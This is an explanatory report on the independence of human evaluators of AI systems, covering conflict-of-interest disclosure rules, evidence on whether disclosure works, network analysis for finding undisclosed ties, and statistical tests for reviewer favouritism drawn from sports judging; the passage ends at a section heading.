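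Researchers examined 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa and three joint exercises by government testing institutes. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the resources behind them had at most partial independence. The researchers distinguish between a charity's grant, which the evaluator controls for as long as it lasts, and a company's free credits, which the company can withdraw. That distinction would apply to the tokens that developers give METR. Twelve projects is a small sample, and some of the evaluators were testing their own models, so the pattern may differ for organisations that assess the leading developers.

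An evaluator can at least disclose the terms of its access, including who can end it and with how much notice, and whether the developer has ever refused a request. The September letter calls for transparency about these terms and for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after unflattering findings. A disclosure rule can reveal that an evaluator lacks this protection but can't provide it.

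The last objection is that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In Bak-Coleman's story, the father finances both the company and its evaluator. He is not the developer, so his money does not in itself breach the ban on developer control. His investment might count as a potential conflict under section 2.4, but only if the evaluator knows about it and considers it relevant.

Donors' finances are often private, and an evaluator can't disclose what its donors won't reveal, but it could make disclosure a condition of accepting a large gift. For instance, anyone who supplies more than a tenth of the budget might have to declare direct investments in AI developers, but not holdings in ordinary stock-market funds. A donor who valued privacy might then take the money elsewhere. Losing the gift would hurt an organisation with few donors, though the evaluator would also learn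 something about the donor from the refusal.

A loophole in AEF-1 shows that an evaluator could hide a conflict and still meet the standard, but this falls well short of showing a lasting bias in the evaluator's findings. Bak-Coleman therefore goes too far when he says that AEF-1 makes clearly captured evaluations look independent. There is still a real risk of false reassurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. The Center is a member of the Forum, and Bak-Coleman names it as an exception to the network of ties he found among the members.

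### Rules with legal force

RAND, one of the Forum's founding members, already follows a more demanding procedure in another field. When the US Public Health Service pays for research at RAND, federal regulation requires the researchers to disclose significant financial interests. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026) assigns its general counsel's office to decide whether an interest is a conflict and to write a plan to manage any conflict it finds. RAND must report conflicts to the funding agency and review the research retrospectively when the rules require it.

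The regulation is more precise than AEF-1. For a publicly traded company, researchers must disclose when payments from the past 12 months and the value of their current shares together exceed $5,000. For a private company, they must disclose any shareholding, which would matter a great deal in AI. They must update their disclosures every year and within 30 days of acquiring a new interest. A management plan can go as far as removing someone from the project or requiring them to sell their shares. The regulation's weakness is that the research institution judges its own staff and usually wants to keep the grant.

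The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its Rule 3526 requires an audit firm to disclose in writing, to the audit committee of its client's board, every relationship that could reasonably be thought to bear on the firm's independence. The firm must do this before it takes the job and at least once a year afterwards. It must also discuss the likely effects with the committee and, in the yearly letter, affirm that it is independent.

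The rule sets no minimum sum or fixed period, so even a small or old tie counts if a reasonable person would worry about it. The audit committee can also act on what is disclosed, because it hires and dismisses the auditor. But some ties are prohibited even when disclosed, such as a member of the audit team owning any shares in the client.

The idea would apply only partly to AI. An audit committee works for shareholders, who need accurate accounts, but an AI developer's board might be content with an evaluator who is too friendly. A regulator, or a public body that pays for the evaluation, would have more reason to object.

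In the European Union, the AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise on the most capable general-purpose models. Commission Implementing Regulation 2025/454 allows the panel up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Act requires members to be independent of AI providers and to publicly declare their interests. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest. Neither AEF-1 nor the Forum's letter provides this combination of a public record and an office that can act on it. However, the experts still fill in their own declarations.

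Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code asks signatories to choose adequately qualified, independent external evaluators for models that could pose systemic risks. They may skip external evaluation if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and cannot find a suitable evaluator. The second exception is understandable when so few people are qualified, but a stricter test of independence would make it easier to invoke, because fewer evaluators would pass. The AI Office has since held a workshop on how to define evaluators' qualifications and independence, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the resulting report.

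Two California bills from 2025 proposed rules for those who assess AI systems. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, based partly on the bodies' independence from the industry. AB 1405 would give the public somewhere to send evidence of an undisclosed tie, which a voluntary checklist does not.

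| Rule | Who discloses | To whom | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Evaluation organisation | Readers of the evaluation | The evaluation fails the voluntary standard if conflicts stay hidden |
| Forum's letter | Evaluation organisation | Not specified | Companies should mitigate the conflict or choose another evaluator |
| US health research rule | Researcher, including spouse's and dependent children's interests | Research institution, which reports conflicts to the funder | Management plan, sale of shares or removal from the project |
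| PCAOB Rule 3526 | Audit firm | Client's audit committee | The committee can reject or replace the firm |
| EU scientific panel | Each expert | AI Office and the public | The AI Office manages or prevents the conflict |

### Whether disclosure works

These rules all assume that people who learn about a conflict will use the information sensibly, and that disclosing it will not make reviewers behave worse. No good experiments have tested either assumption in AI evaluation, so the evidence comes from advice games, medicine and peer review.

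Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore ran the best-known experiment on disclosure, described in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. They first received advice from other volunteers who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were accurate. Others earned more if the guesses were high, and in one version of the game the guessers knew this.

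Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 per jar on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The guessers discounted the advice by about $3 when the conflict was hidden and by about $6 when it was disclosed. Disclosure therefore raised the advice by about $4 but the discount by only about $3, so the average guess rose from about $17 to about $18. As a result, the advisers earned more and the guessers earned less.

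Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or because they feel that biased advice is fairer once the listener has been warned. Both reasons could apply to a reviewer who has just declared shares in a developer and is deciding whether an answer deserves a seven or an eight.

The same three researchers found a similar pattern with estimates of house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Other laboratories have not always found harm. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (2013), by Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters, largely found what its title states. Whether the effect appears, and how large it is, seem to depend on the details of the game. The coin-jar advisers were advising strangers in a laboratory, whereas an AI reviewer has a professional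 reputation and colleagues who may check the scores, so it would be a mistake to expect the same 20% rise in reviewers' scores.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who hears it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it, because refusing would have implied that they thought the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. An evaluation panel could therefore have reviewers declare their ties in writing to an administrator, instead of announcing them in person to the colleagues who will weigh their opinions.

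The most encouraging evidence for disclosure rules is that they can discourage people from taking on conflicts of interest. Sah and Loewenstein reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict were more likely to avoid it when they would have to disclose it. A disclosure rule could therefore improve a reviewer pool even if readers ignore the disclosures, provided some experts sell their shares or decline consulting contracts to avoid reporting them. It would do less about ties that experts can't easily drop, such as shares in a private company or a career spent at one.

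Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the trials' quality and funding source. Doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when industry was listed as the funder as when the government's National Institutes of Health was. They discounted rigorous industry trials as well as weak ones. An honest AI evaluator who discloses a developer's funding might lose credibility in the same way, while a biased one with a less visible tie keeps it.

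Conflict-of-interest statements hardly affected peer reviewers' ratings in a randomised trial by Leslie John and colleagues (2019), which covered 1,480 manuscripts at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Some reviewers received the authors' statements before judging a manuscript and others did not. Average quality ratings were 2.74 out of 5 with the statements and 2.70 without them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The reviewers may have been right to ignore the statements if the papers were sound, but they had no way to work out how much a consulting fee should change a rating.

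Readers of an AI evaluation have the same difficulty, which the evaluator can reduce by publishing the average score with and without the reviewers who have ties. In the 20-reviewer example, A's system led by 0.05 points with everyone included. Without the five reviewers tied to A, and leaving chance aside, it would trail by 0.15. The comparison shows readers that the ranking depends on those five, which a list of affiliations would not. It doesn't prove favouritism, because the five may know something about the system that the others missed.

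## Finding undisclosed ties with network analysis

Reviewers may leave ties out of the affiliations they report, and public records offer a partial check. Papers list authors and often funders, charities file accounts, and system cards credit outside contributors. An analyst can join these records into a graph of people and organisations to look for undisclosed ties and measure how closely a whole reviewer pool is connected to one company.

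### From records to a graph

The analyst first collects records on the reviewers and on the developer under evaluation, such as publications, grant databases, charities' tax filings, company registers, staff pages and CVs. Each source covers only some kinds of tie. A company register may list directors but not lecture fees, and a tax filing may show a grant to an evaluation organisation but not whose salary it paid. It helps to combine sources, as Bak-Coleman did when he used a personal website and a system card to trace Luke Hewitt's past work for OpenAI.

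Some evaluators publish funding figures that an analyst can use directly. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that in 2025 the organization received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. A graph that recorded only whether a tie existed would show no difference between the two companies.

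The analyst then has to work out which records belong to the same person, and names are an unreliable guide. DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, has had to separate 218 researchers called Wei Wang. One person can also appear under several names, perhaps after a marriage or because a journal printed only an initial. Some researchers have an ORCID, an identifying number that they attach to their work. For everyone else, the analyst has to compare employers, dates, fields and co-authors. A looser matching rule will catch more real ties but will also give reviewers more ties that belong to somebody else.

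Each person or organisation in the graph is a point, and each job, grant, shareholding or joint paper is a line between two points. Every line should be labelled with its source so that readers can check it. In Bak-Coleman's map of AI evaluators, readers can trace each connection back to the original document.

Even a small graph can be useful. *Safeguarding Scientific Integrity* (2023) includes one of the six articles in one special issue of a journal, linking each article to its authors, editors and peer reviewers. One guest editor had edited five of the articles and reviewed another. Two articles had significant overlaps in affiliation and authorship among their authors, editors and reviewers.

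Lines also need dates and weights, because a job that ended last month matters more than one that ended ten years ago. One simple rule halves the weight of a tie after a fixed period:

weight today = starting weight × 0.5^(years since the tie ended ÷ half-life)

With a starting weight of 1 and a half-life of two years, a job that ended four years ago has a weight of 0.25. The half-life and the starting weights for different kinds of tie are judgements. An analyst should fix them before looking at any names, because otherwise it would be easy to choose values that flag a reviewer the analyst dislikes.

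### Measuring distance and overlap

The shortest path between a reviewer and a developer is the chain that connects them with the fewest links. A former employee is one link away, and someone who wrote a paper with a current employee is two. A reviewer is four links away if his or her employer takes grants from a charity whose main donor owns shares in the developer. The analyst can flag every reviewer within a set distance, such as two links.

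That rule would miss the shareholding donor, but extending it to four links would flag almost everyone. If each person has 15 contacts and none of the contacts overlap, two links reach 225 people and three reach more than 3,000. Real contacts overlap heavily, so the true numbers are lower, but few people are qualified to judge an advanced AI system. Bhowmick's *How Connected Are Our Conference Review Boards?* found that the review boards of three major data management conferences formed dense co-authorship networks dominated by one large connected group. In such a field, one can learn little about a reviewer from a long path.

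Weights make distance more informative. The analyst can set the length of each link to 1 divided by its weight and add the lengths along the path. The four-year-old job above then has a length of 4. Suppose another reviewer is writing a paper with an employee of the developer, and the analyst gives this collaboration a weight of 0.5 and the employee's job a weight of 1. The path has a length of 2 + 1 = 3, so the current collaborator counts as closer to the developer than the former employee does. Some people would disagree with that ordering, which is a good reason to publish the weights.

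Shared neighbours are contacts that two people have in common, and they can suggest a tie even when the two never worked together. A common measure is:

overlap = shared neighbours ÷ all the distinct neighbours of either person

If a reviewer has 12 contacts, the developer's head of safety has 20, and four people are on both lists, the overlap is 4 of 28 distinct people, or about 14%. Large author lists can inflate this figure. Everyone credited on a system card with 300 contributors would gain 299 contacts, most of whom they may never have met. Dividing the weight of each link by the number of other contributors largely corrects this.

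### Measuring concentration in a pool

An evaluation organisation also needs to know whether its pool as a whole leans towards one company or funder. The basic measure is the share of reviewers with a tie to it. The share of scores those reviewers give is often more useful, because it determines how far an affiliation effect can move the mean. If six reviewers in a pool of 20 have ties, they are 30% of the reviewers, but they could give half the scores if they review more than the others.

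Some concentration arises by luck. A permutation test estimates how much by reshuffling the links at random and comparing the results with the real pattern. Suppose 30 of the 200 members of a pool have ties to one developer, and a panel of 20 chosen from that pool includes seven of them. A random draw would include three on average. A computer hands out the 30 ties at random among the 200 members, counts how many fall on the panel, and repeats this 10,000 times. The result is:

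p-value = (1 + number of shuffles at least as concentrated as the real panel) ÷ (1 + total number of shuffles)

In this case about 160 of the shuffles would put seven or more ties on the panel, which gives a p-value of about 0.016, so chance alone would rarely produce that many.

Another innocent explanation, besides luck, is that the panel needed experts from a field where ties to the developer are common. Suppose it needed ten security specialists and ten physicians. Of the 50 security specialists in the pool, 25 have ties to the developer, compared with only five of the 150 physicians. A fairer test would shuffle the ties separately within each profession. The panel would then have seven or more ties in about 22% of shuffles, so it would no longer look unusual.

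When reviewers have ties to several funders, each shuffle should also preserve each reviewer's and each funder's number of ties. Otherwise the test may mostly detect that some funders are rich, as the test in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* may have done. An analyst who tests 50 unrelated funders and treats any p-value below 0.05 as suspicious should expect two or three false alarms even if chance produced every pattern.

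### Industry ties in social media research

The most thorough recent use of record matching comes from outside AI evaluation. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in Science, Nature, PNAS and four related journals. Using OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, and companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, they looked for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted a tie only if it fell within the journal's disclosure period (three years for Nature, four for PNAS and five for Science). They also checked every job and grant by hand against a source other than OpenAlex.

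Readers could have identified an industry tie from the paper alone in 20% of the papers, while the records showed ties in 49%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one tie within the disclosure period.

These figures do not mean that hundreds of scientists broke the rules. The most common tie was past collaboration, and a joint paper with a Microsoft researcher counted even if the new study was about Facebook. The researchers' defense, that a study of one platform can affect its competitors, is reasonable, but many authors may not have thought of an old co-author as a competing interest. Bak-Coleman drew this distinction when he spoke to Science. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026), he proposed that journals audit their social media papers and correct the record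 where an undisclosed conflict breached their criteria.

Only 21% of the authors had a tie, but a paper has a tie if any one of its authors does. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted the years in which each author received money from or collaborated with each company. The most connected tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the total. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything, was 0.919. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie. An AI evaluation organisation that recruited the best-known experts in a field like this would therefore recruit many people with ties, even if it never looked at their employers.

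The study's editors and peer reviewers are the closest parallel to AI evaluators because they judged other people's work. Of the 80 academic editors in the sample, 34% had an industry tie, as did about 30% of the 82 peer reviewers whose names the journals had published. None of the papers disclosed these ties, although the reviewers may have told the editors privately. Editors with industry ties also handled papers by their own current or recent co-authors in 11% of cases, while the study found no such cases among editors without industry ties.

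Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had an industry tie among their authors, editors or reviewers. This figure is less certain than the others because, for papers with no known tie, they assumed there were two anonymous reviewers who resembled the few who had agreed to be named. Reviewers who agree to be named may well differ from those who stay anonymous.

Comparing the editors' CVs with public records showed how much the records missed. Only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in published funding statements or public lists of awards. People with many funded years are easier to detect, because an analyst needs to find only one of those years. If each year had an independent 14% chance of appearing, an analyst would detect someone with one funded year 14% of the time and someone with ten funded years 78% of the time. Record matching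 is therefore much better at finding long relationships than a single recent payment. However, a researcher who omits one grant may omit them all, so the 78% estimate is probably too high.

The study found that papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves work. This does not show that the companies changed anyone's conclusions. The graph would look the same whether companies drew researchers away from awkward questions or supported people who already preferred convenient ones.

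### Payment records in medicine

Medicine has better records, because drug and device makers in the United States must report many of their payments to doctors in a public database, Open Payments. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* looked up 247 American physicians who had written studies of the surgical implant. It found that 40% had declared no conflict of interest but had received more than $100 from industry over the relevant three years. That figure depends on the $100 threshold, because the largest group of paid authors had declared no conflict and received between $100 and $1,000, which could be little more than the price of a few dinners.

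Two studies of surgical meetings counted only "significant" potential conflicts. In *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations*, 12% of authors had such a conflict and had not disclosed it. *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* found 12.5%. These figures are low partly because most authors had no significant conflict to disclose. At each meeting, about half of those who had one failed to disclose it (82 of 165 and 37 of 73).

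Both studies also had to leave out most of the authors. The first included only 683 of 1,588 and the second only 296 of 792. Results for the excluded authors could be better or worse, so an AI evaluation organisation that checked its reviewer pool would have to report how many reviewers it could not check.

AI has no equivalent of Open Payments. A public list of the fees, grants and free computing that each developer gives to outside experts would help detect undisclosed ties more than a better network graph would, because analysts would no longer have to infer payments from indirect evidence.

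### How conference software detects conflicts

AI conferences already run simple versions of these checks on thousands of people. Many of these conferences use OpenReview, a platform that manages submissions and reviews. According to OpenReview's guide, *How to setup paper matching by calculating affinity scores and conflicts*, the software reports a conflict between two people if they share an institution's web domain in their career histories, share a domain in their email addresses or declared relationships, or have written a paper together. It ignores common domains such as gmail.com, which would otherwise connect strangers.

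Organisers can limit the search to recent years. The example in *Computing Affinity Scores and Conflicts for large venues* uses five years, while ICML, a large machine learning conference, used three for career histories in 2026. Without a limit, the software considers a person's whole history. Organisers can also choose to ignore internships by using a policy named after another conference, NeurIPS. That would be a poor choice for AI evaluation, because readers would want to know about an internship at the developer under test. Organisers can also write their own rules, as *How to create your own Conflict Policy* explains.

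All this depends on what people enter in their profiles. ACL Rolling Review's *Declaring A Conflict Of Interest* (2022) acknowledges that a malicious person could defeat the checks by entering incomplete or false information. The *Chair's guide* for HotCRP, another review system, tells organisers to look for missing conflicts themselves, because the software does not automatically confirm them all.

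The 2021 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence received over 9,000 submissions. *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organisers required DBLP profiles and built a co-authorship graph weighted by the number of joint papers. They counted a reviewer as having a conflict with an author if the two had published a joint paper in the previous five years, had published more than six joint papers at any time, or had submitted a joint paper to that year's conference.

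The organisers also inferred who had supervised whom, which is not listed in publication records. They assumed that an author had supervised a reviewer if the author had started publishing at least five years before the reviewer, had at least ten more papers, and had co-written at least three of the reviewer's first ten. AI evaluators could use the same approach to find a reviewer's former supervisor among a developer's senior staff.

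People can also invent conflicts, usually to keep a critical expert away from their paper, so the AAAI organisers examined anyone who claimed an unusual number of conflicts. One user had listed 35 institutional domains, and another had declared conflicts with 57 people who had not declared one in return. A developer could try the same by claiming that its harshest reviewers had ties to a competitor.

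CLOSET, a system built at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, checks for conflicts of interest that authors failed to report. It combines several bibliographies, distinguishes people with the same name, and explains each result to the organisers. NTU says CLOSET finds in minutes what takes people days, though this is the university's description of its own product.

Leyton-Brown and colleagues tolerated some false conflicts because most papers had many other qualified reviewers. False conflicts are harder to tolerate in an AI evaluation, where the panel may have no replacement for one of the few people who understand a developer's safeguards. The records that reveal conflicts often show expertise too, since people who work on the same problem tend to write papers together. ACL Rolling Review notes that organisers could reduce conflicts by choosing reviewers with the least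 relevant expertise, but the reviews would be bad.

### How many flags are right

Even an accurate check can produce many false accusations if most reviewers have no hidden ties. Suppose an evaluation organisation checks 200 reviewers, of whom 20 have hidden ties. Its method detects 80% of the reviewers with hidden ties and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will find 16 of the 20 and miss four, but it will also flag nine of the 180 reviewers without hidden ties. Of the 25 reviewers flagged, 16, or 64%, will have hidden ties.

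The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (h × d) ÷ (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

Here h is the share of reviewers with hidden ties, d is the detection rate and f is the rate of false matches. If only four of the 200 reviewers had hidden ties, the same method would produce about 13 flags, and only about a quarter would be right because there would be fewer real ties to find.

If there were 20 hidden ties, reducing the false-match rate to 1% would make about 90% of the flags correct. The analyst could get closer to 1% by requiring a second source for every match, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did for jobs and grants, but this would probably miss more real ties.

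### Ties that leave no record

A private consulting fee, a shareholding or a close friendship may never appear in a public document. Bak-Coleman and colleagues list stock ownership, consulting, board membership and unrestricted gifts among the ties their data could miss, so they treat their totals as a lower bound. Shares are a particular problem in AI, where many experts used to work for private companies that do not publish their shareholder lists. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) adds that co-authorship data alone do not show whether two people share a grant or had the same supervisor.

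The gaps also make the method unfair. An academic who publishes often and posts a full CV leaves many ties for an analyst to find, while a consultant who publishes nothing may look independent. If an evaluation organisation excluded everyone with a visible tie, it would lose the more open reviewers and keep some whose conflicts are better hidden. A search that finds no ties should therefore never replace a signed declaration. Graphs are more useful for checking declarations, because reviewers who expect to be checked have more reason to be honest.

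A broad rule can also flag ties that hardly matter. ACL Rolling Review quotes a complaint from researchers at large technology companies that its policy gives them conflicts with 500 colleagues they have never met. In AI evaluation, a shared employer still matters if it developed the system being tested, since even colleagues who have never met may profit from a good score. Having attended the same large university matters much less.

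### Privacy and the right to answer

A map of someone's jobs, grants and relatives can be intrusive even when every item in it is public. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not release their dataset or main code because they could not anonymize the people in the data. That protected individuals from public accusation, but it also means outsiders cannot check the matches, and authors cannot find out whether the team mistakenly linked them to someone else's grant.

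An evaluation organisation can do better for its own reviewers because it knows how to reach them. It could send each flagged reviewer the record behind the flag, give them two weeks to answer, and have someone outside the evaluation decide what to do next. In the example of 200 reviewers, nine of the 25 people who received such a letter would have no hidden tie, so the organisation should ask about the record rather than allege misconduct. A reviewer who can show that a grant belonged to someone else with the same name should also be able to have the false link deleted, so that it does not reappear at the next evaluation.

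Some true answers will be private. ICML lets people show certain sensitive conflicts only to its programme chairs, who can ask an integrity officer to make confidential enquiries if they doubt one. An AI evaluator could similarly tell readers that a reviewer withdrew because of a personal relationship without naming the other person.

Analysts outside the evaluation organisation have less access and should give people the same chance to reply before publishing their names. Bak-Coleman asked for corrections when the map was published, and by then a mistaken link could already damage someone's reputation.

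## Testing scores for favouritism

An evaluation organisation that knows which reviewers have ties to a developer can check whether those reviewers score the developer's systems more generously than other reviewers do. Both groups must score the same outputs, so that a gap between their scores can't come from a difference in quality. The reviewers with ties must also score other developers' outputs, to show whether they favour one developer or are generous to everyone.

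### Separating favour from leniency

In the earlier example of 20 reviewers, developer A's system deserved 7.00 and its rival's 7.15, and five reviewers with ties to A gave its system 0.8 points too much. Suppose those five are also a little lenient and add 0.1 to every score. The averages would be:

| | A's system | Rival's system |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers with ties to A | 7.90 | 7.25 |
| Other reviewers | 7.00 | 7.15 |
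| Gap | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The 0.10 gap on the rival's system is leniency. Subtracting it from the 0.90 gap on A's system leaves an affiliation effect of 0.80.

With many reviewers and outputs, the analyst can turn the earlier model of a score into a regression:

y<sub>ij</sub> = q<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>j</sub> + βT<sub>ij</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

Here y<sub>ij</sub> is the score that reviewer j gives output i, q<sub>i</sub> is the output's quality, and s<sub>j</sub> is the reviewer's severity, which is negative for harsh reviewers. T<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the reviewer has a tie to the developer whose system produced the output, and 0 otherwise. β is the average affiliation effect and e<sub>ij</sub> is noise. The analyst estimates q, s and β together, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a β at least as far from zero as the estimate.

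The 0.80 in the table might also come from reviewers adding 0.4 points to A's score and taking 0.4 off the rival's. To tell these possibilities apart, the same reviewers would have to score a third developer's system in which none of them has a stake.

Much of the experience with this method comes from sports judging, because judges' nationalities are public and several judges score every performance. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, applied a similar regression to 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event in which skiers perform tricks in a large channel of snow. They estimated each judge's severity separately for every season, since it can change with experience. Up to the 2017/18 season, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than their colleagues did, on a 100-point scale. In a simpler check, these judges gave a compatriot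 the panel's highest score in about 28% of runs, compared with the 20% expected of a fair judge on a panel of five.

Researchers often don't correct for judges' severity. Braeunig (2025), in *National bias in international sports judging*, found 34 studies of whether judges favour compatriots, and half of them did not make this correction. The 12 that corrected for severity within a regression all found significant favouritism, though not in every sport they covered. Where studies reported comparable figures, the favouritism ranged from 13% to 50% of the standard deviation of different judges' scores for the same performance. There was much less evidence that judges mark down their compatriots' rivals. Six studies tested for this, and the only one that both found it and corrected for severity estimated the penalty at 5 to 7% of that standard deviation.

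### A model for rating scales

The regression treats every step on a scale as equal. On a five-point scale, though, reviewers may give a 4 quite freely and almost never give a 5. The many-facet Rasch model allows for this by estimating how hard each step is. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one version to people's ratings of summaries and another to AI models' ratings:

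log(P<sub>c+1</sub> ÷ P<sub>c</sub>) = θ<sub>i</sub> − ρ<sub>r</sub> − δ<sub>d</sub> − τ<sub>c</sub>

P<sub>c</sub> is the probability that a rater gives the score c, and P<sub>c+1</sub> is the probability of the next score up. The left side is therefore the logarithm of the odds between two neighbouring scores. θ<sub>i</sub> is the quality of summary i, and ρ<sub>r</sub> is the severity of rater r, with higher values for stricter raters. δ<sub>d</sub> is how hard it is to score well on dimension d, such as clarity, and τ<sub>c</sub> is how hard it is to move from score c to the next. On a five-point scale, c runs from 1 to 4.

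To test for favouritism, an analyst can add βT<sub>ri</sub> to the right side, where T<sub>ri</sub> is again 1 for a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose an untied reviewer is equally likely to give an answer a 3 or a 4. If β is 0.5, an equally severe reviewer with a tie has odds of about 1.65 to 1 in favour of the 4. If we consider only those two scores, the probability of a 4 rises from 50% to 62%.

Analysts can also use the Rasch model without the extra term and look for scores it fails to predict. This is less informative, because an odd score can have many causes. A 2004 figure skating study covered in Braeunig's review did this, and could identify national bias only as a probable cause of some of the odd scores.

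Researchers in AI evaluation have used Rasch models to study how severely raters score. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied them to nine AI models that rated hate speech, and found that the models differed systematically from human raters in severity and in how they used the scale. AI models have no careers or shares, so the results don't bear on reviewers' ties to developers. HealthBench's data can't show the effect of such ties because it is anonymous, and GDPval's can't because OpenAI engaged all the graders, which left no untied group for comparison. None of this work estimates how much affiliation affects the scores human reviewers give AI systems.

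### How many scores a test needs

A small panel can easily miss favouritism that is large enough to matter. The number of scores that each group must give the developer's outputs is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ Δ²

σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a score and Δ is the gap the analyst wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it detects a real gap of size Δ four times out of five. With a standard deviation of 1 point and a gap of 0.3 points, n is about 174. On a panel of six with three tied members, everyone would have to score 58 of the developer's outputs. At GDPval's pace of over an hour per comparison, the 348 scores would take more than eight weeks of full-time work.

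Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes the analyst already knows how severe each reviewer is. If the analyst has to estimate severity from the same evaluation, using a table of four averages like the one above, each average needs about 349 scores. Records of the reviewers' past scores on other developers' systems would bring that number back towards 174.

Larger effects are easier to detect, but one output per reviewer is usually not enough. If the 20 reviewers in the example each score one answer from A's system, the test has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the 0.8-point favour that reversed the ranking. If they each score ten answers, the test would almost certainly detect the favour. Adding items can't remove the shift in the average, as the example showed earlier, but it helps reveal where the shift comes from.

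If the organisation wants to measure favouritism across the whole pool of reviewers, having each reviewer score more answers does not make up for having too few reviewers, because some reviewers with ties to the developer will favour it more than others. If their individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, an analyst needs about 22 tied reviewers to detect an average effect of 0.3 points reliably, however many answers each of them scores. Few panels for advanced AI systems have 22 members, with or without ties.

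For the same reason, a test that finds no favouritism may be weak evidence that there is none. From the 2018/19 season, freeski halfpipe competitions dropped the highest and lowest score for each run, and judges' estimated favouritism towards compatriots fell from 0.365 points to 0.125, which was no longer statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range of about −0.1 to 0.4 points for the later estimate, so the judges may have stopped favouring compatriots or carried on as before. Krumer and colleagues also report that judges gave compatriots the top score less often, which makes an improvement more likely, but more than 15,000 scores under the new rule were not enough to settle the question.

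### Figure skating and ski jumping

The economist Eric Zitzewitz tested whether figure skating and ski jumping judges favoured compatriots, and how the rest of the panel responded. He first compared judges' marks for compatriots with their colleagues' marks for the same performance, allowing for each judge's leniency. He then checked whether those colleagues marked an athlete differently when one of the athlete's compatriots sat on the panel. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), he reports that judges favoured compatriots in both sports and seemed to adjust their favouritism to the stakes, the level of scrutiny and how subjective the mark was.

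Zitzewitz (2014) explains in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* that ski jumpers got a higher score from a judge from their own country, but the other four judges each lowered theirs slightly, which left the jumper no better off. In figure skating, the other judges raised their scores too, which added to the skater's advantage.

A simple comparison of tied and untied reviewers can therefore mislead. Suppose one of five judges adds 0.4 points to a compatriot's score and the other four each take off 0.1. The gap between the tied judge and the others is 0.5, but the athlete's average hasn't changed. If the other four each add 0.2 instead, the gap is only 0.2 but the average rises by 0.24. An AI evaluator who looked only at the gap would worry more about the first panel, even though its average didn't change. The evaluator could instead compare panels that include a tied reviewer with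 panels that don't, or keep reviewers from learning about one another's ties and scores.

Zitzewitz attributes the contrast partly to who picks the judges. Ski jumping's international federation chose the judges for events like the Olympics and tended to pick the least biased, while in figure skating the national federations chose and tended to pick the most biased. Ski jumping judges showed less favouritism at lower-level competitions, apparently to protect their chances of judging at the Olympics. Skating judges showed more favouritism at lower-level competitions, possibly because of pressure from their federations. An AI developer that nominates its own reviewers could likewise pick those most biased in its favour.

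Later research supports only part of this account. *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, by Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, examined ski jumping between the 2010/11 and 2016/17 seasons and confirmed that judges favoured compatriots, but it did not find that the other judges marked those athletes differently. Favouritism is well established, but there is much less evidence that fair-minded colleagues will cancel it out.

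### Signs of vote trading

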